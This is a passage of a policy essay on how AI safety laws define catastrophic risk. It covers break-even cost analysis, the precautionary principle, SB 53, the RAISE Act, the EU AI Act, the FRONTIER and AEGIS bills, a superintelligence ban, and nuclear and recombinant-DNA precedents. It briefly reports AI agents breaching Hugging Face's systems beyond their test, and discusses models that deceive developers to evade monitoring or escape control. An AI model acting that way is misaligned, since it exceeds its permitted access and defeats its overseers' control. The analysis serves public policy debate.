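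The assumption that both laws reduce the risk by the same amount favored the disclosure law. A licensing system might reduce the risk by 50%, in which case it would break even at a risk of 4%. Disclosure would break even at the same level if it reduced the risk by only 0.5%. The comparison depends on how much each law costs per unit of risk it removes. Even if licensing eliminated the risk, it would not break even at a risk below 2%. Disclosure would, as long as it reduced the risk by more than 1%.

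### Laws that keep options open

Sunstein (2006) suggested another reason to act before the danger is clear. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. An investor who buys an option pays a small sum for the right to make a large purchase later, and loses only that sum if she decides against it.

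In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) build a program for AI on a similar idea. They assume that within ten years AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody can predict what it will be able to do. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee AI because its military uses are so important, and that they will need years to learn to oversee it well. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on preparing to write them.

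Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would get information to people who can use it. Companies would publish their safety frameworks and send more sensitive details confidentially to a federal agency. Auditors would later check both the frameworks and whether companies followed them. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, which was later abandoned. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months.

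Winter and Bullock also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects only employees who work on catastrophic risks. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal. Congress can protect employees who report such dangers without foreseeing the dangers itself.

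Under the other proposals, the government would hire more AI experts than it currently needs, create a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency, and help companies protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock also recommend letting agencies update legal definitions. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses the same figure. Within months of SB 1047's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

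Winter and Bullock oppose licensing and bans because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and because new technologies have usually done more good than harm. They admit that the second reason is a rough rule of thumb. It is also an argument from past cases, and critics reject such arguments when forecasters use them to estimate the chance of extinction. If we can't judge how dangerous AI is from earlier technologies, we also can't use them to conclude that it is safe.

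The program also postpones a difficult decision. Governments are supposed to act when it becomes clear they must, but officials and companies will disagree about when that is. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect when a stated condition occurs, but they don't propose one for AI. A legislature that wrote such a condition would have to describe the danger fairly precisely. The main advantage of this approach is that it could do so later, with better information. But if that information never came, critics could still object that the danger was too vague.

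### When a law makes things worse

The invented example assumed that a law reduces risk, but nobody knows how much a new AI law would reduce it, and some laws might increase it. A licensing system could concentrate power in a few companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. It could also delay people who need advanced models to repair software or develop vaccines. Winter and Bullock add that if democracies restrict AI research, authoritarian governments will almost certainly continue theirs.

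The formula can include this possibility. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a law reduces the risk by 10% and a 40% chance that it increases the risk by 2.5%. On average it reduces the risk by 5%, as in the example. But if the increase were 15%, the two effects would cancel out, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the law. Supporters of strong measures often argue that the danger is greater than others think, but that doesn't help their case if the measure is as likely to add to the danger as to reduce it.

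Defenders can reply that having no law is also a policy whose effect on risk nobody has measured. For some laws, it is much easier to tell whether the effect is good or bad than how large it is. Publishing safety tests might give attackers ideas, but the draft of SB 53 let companies remove details to protect cybersecurity or public safety. It is hard to think of another way the law would make a catastrophe much more likely. Whether licensing would reduce the risk is much less clear. Arbel and colleagues argued in 2024 that the United States could safely regulate more because China and the European Union were already regulating more than it was. This is a reasonable answer to someone who opposes all regulation, but it doesn't show that a country could make every new model wait for a license without falling behind.

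Winter and Bullock decided against recommending broader emergency powers for the president because of the danger of government abuse. Writers on AI catastrophe have often wanted to expand these powers, since a runaway AI or an engineered virus would require quick action. Winter and Bullock cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend AI development raises the same worry. It would give the government an important option in an emergency, but an official could misuse it when there is no emergency.

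### Precaution on both sides

Maximin has a related problem. At worst, allowing AI development could lead to human extinction, but so could restricting it, if AI would have prevented a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic. When the worst cases are equally bad, maximin provides no reason to choose one option over the other.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle are even worse, because they forbid any action that might be dangerous until someone proves it safe. Nobody can prove that either AI or restricting it is safe. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein calls the principle incoherent because there are risks on all sides, including from the precautions themselves.

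One reply is to use a weaker version of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" (the full text is in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers this kind of precaution quite sensible. It rules out only the argument that a legislature must have proof before it acts, and it doesn't forbid anything.

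Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI, because precaution is a general principle of that law and states have a duty to protect life. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires. Even if they are right that states are obliged to act, a government would have to decide which measures met that obligation.

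Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible helps with the problem that regulation can have a catastrophic worst case too. For a disclosure law to cause extinction, a disaster capable of killing everyone would have to be coming, AI would have to be able to stop it, and the law would have to delay that AI until it was too late. Legislators can reasonably ignore this scenario, though they would have more reason to worry about it with a long ban. But as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a scenario as unrealistic has already made a rough judgment about its probability, so maximin reduces the need for probability estimates but doesn't remove it.

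The last objection is that a large enough loss can justify anything. In the invented example, the licensing system broke even at 40%. If a supporter says extinction would be a thousand times worse than losing $1 trillion, the figure drops to 0.04%, and if she says a million times worse, it drops to 0.00004%. Someone else could use the same method to demand faster AI development in case we need it to deflect an asteroid. Winter and Bullock make a similar point against treating extinction as an infinite loss, since AI might also prevent an extinction, which would be an infinite benefit.

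The best reply is to leave extinction out of the calculation where possible. If the loss is only $100 billion, the disclosure law breaks even at 4%. A legislator can consider that figure without valuing the whole human future. She should also compare the law with other uses of the money, as in Sunstein's example of a society with many hazards.

Winter and Bullock's own argument about spending does poorly on that test. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open, and they would accept a 95% chance that the money for a given measure was wasted. A 5% chance of success isn't tiny, but people could make the same argument for preventing pandemics or nuclear war, and no government can spend an almost unlimited amount on everything. A better defense of their proposals is that most of them are cheap.

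### What a legislature has to know in advance

The main kinds of AI law differ in how well legislators have to answer the four questions about harm, route, likelihood and duty before they vote.

| Kind of law | Harm | Route | Likelihood | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A broad category | Can stay open | A rough range is enough | Publish plans and test results |
| Incident reporting | A list of events | Mostly open, but the list reflects guesses about it | A rough range is enough | Report by a deadline |
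| Strict liability | A threshold for damages | A court traces it afterwards | Left mainly to developers and insurers | Pay for the harm |
| Licensing | A level of risk that is too high | The regulator needs tests for it | Must be high, or the license very effective | Show that the model is safe enough |
| Ban | A definition of the forbidden system | Can stay open if no safeguard would be enough | Must be high, or the loss immense | Don't build it |

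Incident reporting requires slightly more foresight than disclosure because someone has to decide which events count. The list in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 included the theft of model weights, injuries from a loss of control, and cases outside testing in which a model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring. Such a list can miss a new kind of accident. The draft partly made up for that by letting the public report incidents too, although only the kinds on the list.

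Strict liability is the most direct alternative to defining the danger in advance. The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would apply when a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over any 12-month period. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly. The bill would therefore cover catastrophes whose causes nobody had foreseen. It would also leave the developer, which knows more about its models than the legislature does, to decide how much to spend on prevention.

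The bill is stricter with developers that release a model's weights for anyone to download. They would be liable for five years for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes involving the model or modified versions of it. This brings back some of the uncertainty that strict liability was supposed to avoid, since developers would have to guess what a court would later consider foreseeable. Victims would also still have to prove causation, and the developer might be unable to pay. Arbel and colleagues conclude that lawsuits can't be the main protection, because courts are slow and AI harms are often hard to trace.

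Some proposals would require companies to get approval before developing a new system or using one in a new setting. Making the applicant prove that its system is safe doesn't solve the problem of vagueness, because the regulator still needs some way to recognize a good application and can't test for a danger that nobody has described.

The best example from Arbel and colleagues is an OpenAI experiment in which a coding error reversed the objective of a training run, so the model learned to produce the text that people rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues say this should count as a major accident and want oversight of training as well as release. But applicants could not have disclosed the error in a license application, because they didn't know about it. A rule requiring developers to monitor every training run might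 have caught it, but people write such rules after learning about accidents, and regulators would learn about accidents from incident reports.

Legislators considering a ban can leave more questions open than those considering licenses, because they don't need to know which safeguards work if they believe none will. But a ban gives up all the benefits of the forbidden technology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that those benefits are worth $1 trillion and that the ban removes the risk completely. If the catastrophe would also cause a loss of $1 trillion, the ban breaks even only if the catastrophe is otherwise certain. If the loss would be $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the ban breaks even at a probability of 1%. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence therefore have to defend their estimates of the risk of extinction or something close to it, rather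 than rely on the kinds of disaster that SB 53 covers. Those estimates have the weakest evidence.

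## Whether the laws' definitions of catastrophe are vague

A disclosure law must define the catastrophe that developers have to write about, whereas a ban on superintelligence must define superintelligence. Most of the American laws and bills define catastrophe by setting a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, listing a few ways a model might cause it, and describing how closely the model must be connected with the harm.

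| Text | Size of harm | Listed routes | Link to the model, and exclusions | What the definition triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" or $500 million in damage | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model with little supervision; other harms of similar gravity | Caused or "materially enabled" by the developer; excludes public information | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audits, liability |
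| SB 53 (California, 2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; cyberattacks and certain crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control | A "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will "materially contribute"; excludes public information, lawful federal activity and lost share value | Published framework, risk assessments |
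| RAISE Act as first passed (New York, June 2025) | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Weapons of mass destruction; crimes by an unsupervised model | Caused or "materially enabled" by the developer; a stricter test where another person inflicts the harm | Safety protocol, ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No number; "significant impact" on the EU market | None in the Act; four in its Code of Practice | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects; only risks specific to the most capable models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
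| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | SB 53's routes, plus help with a cyber weapon | Close to SB 53 | Audits and assessments; suspension if the risk is "imminent" |
| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft, October 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Biological weapon; cyberattack; escape from control | A foreseeable, imminent risk from a listed route | Court order halting a model |
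| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Destruction of humanity or loss of human control | Any | What the system could do, whether or not it does it | Permanent ban, prison terms |

Critics of SB 1047 could fairly complain that the bill left unclear which harms it covered. It never defined "mass casualties", and its list of harms ended with a catch-all for others of comparable severity. SB 53 replaces "mass casualties" with a number and has no catch-all. New York's final RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are broadly similar to SB 53.

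The EU AI Act has the vaguest definition of those in force. It defines a "systemic risk" partly by effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", which doesn't tell a developer whether election propaganda counts. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply, is more specific. Its signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers that don't sign it have less guidance on which risks count.

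### SB 53, phrase by phrase

The final analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the full definition. The size of the harm is the clearest part. Lawyers might dispute whether a broken arm is a "serious injury", but that would matter only if the number of victims were close to 50. The dollar figure is a little harder to apply because the definition excludes a fall in the value of shares but doesn't make clear whether other financial losses count. For example, a cyberattack that grounded every flight in the country for two days could cost far more than $1 billion without damaging any property.

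The harm must also arise from "a single incident". If an unsupervised model stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies, the total would be $2 billion, but someone would have to decide whether that was one incident or a thousand. The Future of Life Institute's liability bill mostly avoids this problem by also adding up the harm over 12 months.

The incident has to involve a model doing one of three things. The model could provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

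Summaries of the law tend to blur this structure. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualty threshold and the three routes as four separate kinds of catastrophic risk, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) presents the routes as examples. Under the law's text, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets the threshold and involves one of the three routes. A model that might escape its developer's control therefore poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could harm more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The definition also excludes a model that could kill a thousand people by an unlisted route, such as giving bad medical advice.

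The list leaves out ordinary hacking. SB 53 would probably not cover Ball and Rozenshtein's phishing attack on a power plant, even if the attack did ten times the damage they imagined, because a person directs it and the law's list of weapons doesn't include software. The FRONTIER Act fills this gap by adding help with a "cyber weapon", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

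The remaining words require judgment. SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable" but doesn't say who must be able to foresee it or on what evidence. It also requires the risk to be "material", which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in 100,000. Courts have long interpreted that word in securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its size. If a California court borrowed that approach, a small chance of a very large harm could be material, and the court would need the kind of estimate that forecasters can't agree on.

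A model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but a terrorist also needs money, equipment and usually some knowledge of his own to cause it. The law partly clarifies this by excluding information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar" form from sources other than foundation models, the broad class of general AI models that includes frontier models. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

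### A toxin test

Suppose a developer recruits 40 people without scientific training and asks them to plan the production of a known toxin. Half of them use its unreleased model and the other half use only a search engine. Experts judge 12 of the 20 plans from the first group workable, and four of the 20 from the second. (The numbers are invented.)

A toxin released in a crowded station could injure more than 50 people, so the harm is large enough, and helping to make a chemical or biological weapon is one of the routes to harm that the definition lists. The company could argue that the help wasn't "expert-level", because eight of the 20 plans were still no good. That argument is weak if the model corrected mistakes that a specialist would have corrected.

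Even if every fact the model gave is in a library, as the company could also point out, the second group had access to public sources too and did much worse. That is good evidence that the model offered something those sources didn't. After such a test, the company could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. The model's contribution also looks material, since it tripled the number of workable plans, although an attacker would still have to carry one out.

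The hardest question is whether the risk is material. The test gave the company fairly good answers about the harm and the route, but it can't show how many people want to poison a train station. Suppose the company's security staff put the chance that a user will attempt such an attack and harm more than 50 people at one in 1,000 a year, while an outside reviewer puts it at one in 50. SB 53 doesn't settle whether either figure is high enough to be material.

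The original RAISE Act would probably have led to a different result. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in a harm that could have been "reasonably prevented". These conditions applied when someone other than the developer inflicted the harm, as a poisoner would. An attack with a yearly chance of one in 50 is unlikely, so the developer could have argued that the law didn't cover the toxin risk. New York's first definition was narrower than California's but no clearer, because a judge would have had to interpret "probable" and "substantial" instead of "material".

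Under SB 53, the company loses little by treating a doubtful risk as material. It would assess the risk using the method in its own framework and publish a summary of the results when it released the model, leaving out details that might help a poisoner. It could still sell the model. The Assembly committee says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company that wrongly decides the risk is immaterial might face a penalty of up to $1 million, but it could make a penalty less likely by explaining its reasoning in the report.

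The same doubt matters much more under the FRONTIER Act. The act uses nearly the same words to define the "imminent catastrophic risk" that would allow the commerce secretary to suspend work on a model or, according to BillTrack50, restrict its deployment. A company facing an emergency order would want to know whether a one-in-1,000 chance was material, and so would an official who had to defend the order in court.

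### "Imminent" risk

The word "imminent" is supposed to limit this power to emergencies. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Impending" is a synonym for "imminent", so it doesn't clarify the term. "Present" is worse, because it describes the risk and not the harm. The toxin risk is present as soon as the model is available, even if nobody is likely to attempt an attack for decades. Read literally, the definition would allow the secretary to act against any catastrophic risk that exists today. A court would probably resist that reading because it would make the word "imminent" pointless, but the bill contains little to support another.

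US workplace safety law has a better definition of imminence. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. This links imminence to how long the government would otherwise take. Under a similar rule for AI, if a normal review of a model took six months, a harm that could reasonably be expected within six months would justify an emergency order. An official would still have to judge what harm to expect, but the company and the court would know what period that judgment covered.

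Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, also depends on imminence. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the threshold. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order. The draft would also bar other agencies from suspending a model. Anthropic had reason to want this clause, because in June the administration had forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

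Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared this power to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The comparison supports going to a judge but not the threshold, because danger to a single worker is enough under the 1970 act.

### Bans defined by the outcome

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's definition of superintelligence includes systems able to plan and carry out actions that could destroy humanity or take away human control, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). This definition doesn't depend on a count of victims, and few people would call the destruction of humanity an unclear harm. But a regulator has to identify a forbidden system before the system acts, and no safe test can confirm that a system is able to destroy humanity. A test can show that a model fails at a necessary step, such as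 breaking into a well-defended network, but a model that passes a separate test of every step might still be unable to combine them.

The bill also prohibits developing such a system. Developers learn much of what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a company could find out that it had built a forbidden system after it had broken the law. Certain people who violate the ban recklessly could face up to 20 years in prison, and courts are strictest about vagueness when the penalty is prison. The recklessness requirement gives an engineer some protection, because recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it. But if colleagues had told her that there was a 2% chance the next model would be superintelligent, a jury would have to decide whether 2% was substantial.

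The sponsors don't rely on this definition alone. The bill would temporarily halt the development of certain advanced models and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's permission to develop or release models that met technical requirements. The department could also restrict systems that showed dangerous capabilities associated with superintelligence. In practice, officials would mostly rely on these provisions, since they can apply them before anyone has lost control of a system. The provisions use measures that stand in for the outcome, and lawmakers have to choose measures that track the danger reasonably well.

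### Computation and revenue as substitutes

The most common substitute is the amount of computation used in training. Goodwin lists the criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the law's definitions each year, including whether developers can tell that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Computation does well on both because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an outsider can estimate the amount from the hardware.

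The computation used to train a model doesn't directly measure how dangerous the model is, though. Developers can give a small model some of a stronger model's abilities, at a fraction of the cost, by training it on the stronger model's answers. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both count the computation used to modify a model after its first training, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 operations by dividing the work into stages. But neither law's threshold counts the computation a model uses when it runs, and many models solve harder problems when they have longer to work on them. The EU presumes that a model needs the strictest oversight at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can apply either number exactly, but nobody has shown that dangerous abilities begin at either one.

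The computation threshold is easier to defend when it is used only to determine who has to test for danger. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds it wastes some money on tests, whereas banning models above the same threshold could deprive the public of a useful technology. In both cases, the more serious error is to miss a dangerous model that used less computation, and a more exact number wouldn't prevent that.

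Revenue is another exact but imperfect substitute. SB 53 reserves its main duties for frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework. A proposal Anthropic made in June 2026 would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That would include the start-up once its research budget passed $1 billion.

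Such numbers need updating, and legislators disagree about who should do it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. After opponents objected to the bill, lawmakers replaced this power with the annual review by the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations to the legislature. The review covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. The department doesn't have to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-person threshold could stay the same long after the computing threshold has changed.

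### Whether the thresholds are too high

Some of the strongest supporters of AI safety laws find that threshold clear but too high. Nathan Calvin's advocacy group, Encode, co-sponsored SB 53 and so helped pass a law with the same threshold. But thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's draft set "an absurdly high bar" for blocking a model.

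Calvin's positions may be consistent, because SB 53 uses the number to determine which risks a company has to write about, while the draft uses it to determine when the government can stop a model. He also objected to the draft's other conditions. The head of the agency would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. The department also could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. If the threshold were wrong, only Congress could change it.

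Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the threshold from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" such thresholds. The blogger at thezvi includes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers it with the example of the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. He writes that without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the breach "would not trigger anything".

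The blocking power depends on harm that a model might do in the future, so nobody would have to die before the government could use it. A department lawyer could present the Hugging Face breach as evidence that the same model might do far more damage next time. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, but the government might still have been able to use the power. The imminence requirement would be a greater obstacle, since the lawyer would have to show that a much worse attack was close. Cimino also said the draft required companies to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems, which sounds very much like the Hugging Face breach.

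The criticism works better against SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which determines what developers must report. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts if the risk has "materialized", which presumably means that the harm reached the threshold. The Hugging Face breach doesn't seem to meet any of these conditions. To satisfy the bill's opponents, California's lawmakers had limited several categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which made the reporting duty clearer but less useful.

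The remaining category is much vaguer and depends most on judgment. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the only category that might cover the year's most famous AI accident, the Hugging Face breach, if the agents deceived OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that it was testing the agents' hacking skills, and the state could answer that OpenAI was not testing whether they would attack another company.

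It is also unclear whether the EU's rules cover the breach. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software platform doesn't obviously do any of these things, though it might if the intruders exposed personal data or ruined valuable files. The Code of Practice is more helpful, because it sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies have placed on the European market, and the breach began in a test with an unreleased model. A European regulator could make a case for requiring a report, and could do so more easily than California, because none of the EU's categories requires 50 victims.

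Legislators can lower a reporting threshold without much risk, since reporting a minor incident takes little work. They could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems, regardless of the damage. That requirement would be as exact as the 50-person threshold, and a company would know within days whether it applied.

### Duties tied to stages of development

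Lawmakers can also avoid disputes about the size of a future catastrophe by tying duties to something the developer does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, several of which work this way. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) gives the fullest account of the five principles.

Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, start using it internally and release it. Government agencies or accredited outsiders would test and audit models, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or lacked the safeguards required for its level of ability. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve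 the next one, but only after a large gain in ability, and the regulator could extend the wait.

A developer can give the date it started training a model or released it. The start of internal use is less definite, because a few engineers may try an unfinished model long before the whole company adopts it, but a statute could define it by a number of users. None of the duties tied to these events requires the developer to decide first whether the risk is material. Assessing risk before training would also make up for one weakness of SB 53. Under that law, developers publish their assessments only when they release a model, and they report on internal use confidentially, normally every three months.

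Powers to block a model require more judgment, since someone has to decide what is unacceptable and which safeguards match which abilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that this can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before with "a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger behind thezvi similarly says he can't see how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't satisfy on paper without taking it seriously.

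The waiting period is less open to this criticism, because it would apply even if the evaluators found nothing wrong. It would give them time to look for problems without having to know in advance what those problems were. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would still let AI progress speed up dramatically. The length is easy to change, and Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial with a wait of only 14 days. It is harder to draft definitions of a large gain in ability and of using a model to improve its successor. For example, an engineer who asks the new model to find a bug in the training software is arguably using it to improve its successor.

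Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and he thinks complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. If Congress got a definition wrong, a state law or a court could still deal with a harm the federal text missed. The October draft left state liability law alone but would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called that draft "pretty reasonable", praised the essay but pointed out that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He suggested writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it. Cimino had said in October that the company was still working out "if or how" it could turn Amodei's earlier proposals for slowing development into the language of a law.

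## How law treated earlier technologies with uncertain dangers

Congress had a similar drafting problem with nuclear power in 1954. It wanted private companies to build reactors and knew that an accident could be terrible, but the United States had no commercial reactors yet. The Atomic Energy Act told the Atomic Energy Commission to make sure that reactors would provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress left the commission to decide what those words meant. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the act never defined them.

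Defenders of AI laws can cite this as proof that legislators have acted on a poorly defined danger before, though Congress understood some parts of the danger and not others, as lawmakers did with most earlier technologies.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 physicists knew that if a reactor's cooling failed, the core could melt and release radioactive material, and doctors had seen what radiation did to the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in damage, but nobody could calculate how likely such an accident was.

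The Atomic Energy Commission regulated reactors without a numerical probability of a serious accident. It told Congress in 1956 that safety depended on recognizing all possible accidents, designing reactors to make them acceptably unlikely, and using containment and distance to protect the public if one happened. Its engineers made pessimistic assumptions about certain accidents to put an upper limit on the harm, and they required several layers of protection in case one failed. They didn't directly address how safe a reactor had to be.

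According to the NRC's history, engineers had no way to quantify reactor safety until the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, 21 years after the act. Outside reviewers found that the study understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission then told the agency to explain its safety objectives better.

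The NRC adopted numerical goals in August 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death from other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. Cancer killed about one American in 500 each year at the time, so the cancer goal allowed roughly two deaths a year per million people, a limit 50 times stricter than the one Chauncey Starr had suggested.

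These numbers still didn't define "adequate protection". In 1990 the commissioners said risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and that adequate protection was a judgment about each plant and its site. The 1986 policy also said the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material should be below one in a million per reactor per year, but it didn't define the term precisely. The staff gave up on a definition in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make this goal far stricter than the two health goals. Travers (2001) told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy "was not a regulation", although it influenced later regulatory decisions.

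Risk calculations can also look more exact than they are. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same reactor design and the same owner. The newer plant's calculated risk of an accident was at first about 13 times the older one's, but only twice after recalculation.

The goals also cover only deaths, although the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents forced whole towns to move. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff asked the commissioners whether to explore a separate policy on property damage outside the plant, but the commissioners chose to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead. SB 53 covers economic harm more explicitly than the nuclear goals do, with a threshold of $1 billion in property damage.

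Nuclear regulators worked for their first two decades without an agreed probability of catastrophe, which supports defenders of AI laws against critics who want one before any law passes. The nuclear precedent doesn't support a law that leaves unspecified how AI would cause harm, because engineers understood from the start how a reactor could cause harm.

### Recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering in the early 1970s is a closer parallel to AI, because the feared harm was hypothetical. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus could escape from a laboratory, infect people and give them cancer, though no such accident had happened. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, roughly 150 people, most of them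 scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how the work could resume.

Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each rank to a level of containment, without trying to calculate the odds of an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities of the kind used for the deadliest germs. They also called for weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and they prohibited a few experiments, such as inserting genes for potent toxins.

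Although the danger was largely a guess, the guidelines set clear duties, and a biologist could look up her experiment to find out what kind of laboratory she needed. This is good evidence against the claim that a vague danger must produce a vague law, but weaker evidence for legislation, because the guidelines weren't a statute. They applied to research that the NIH funded, and companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none.

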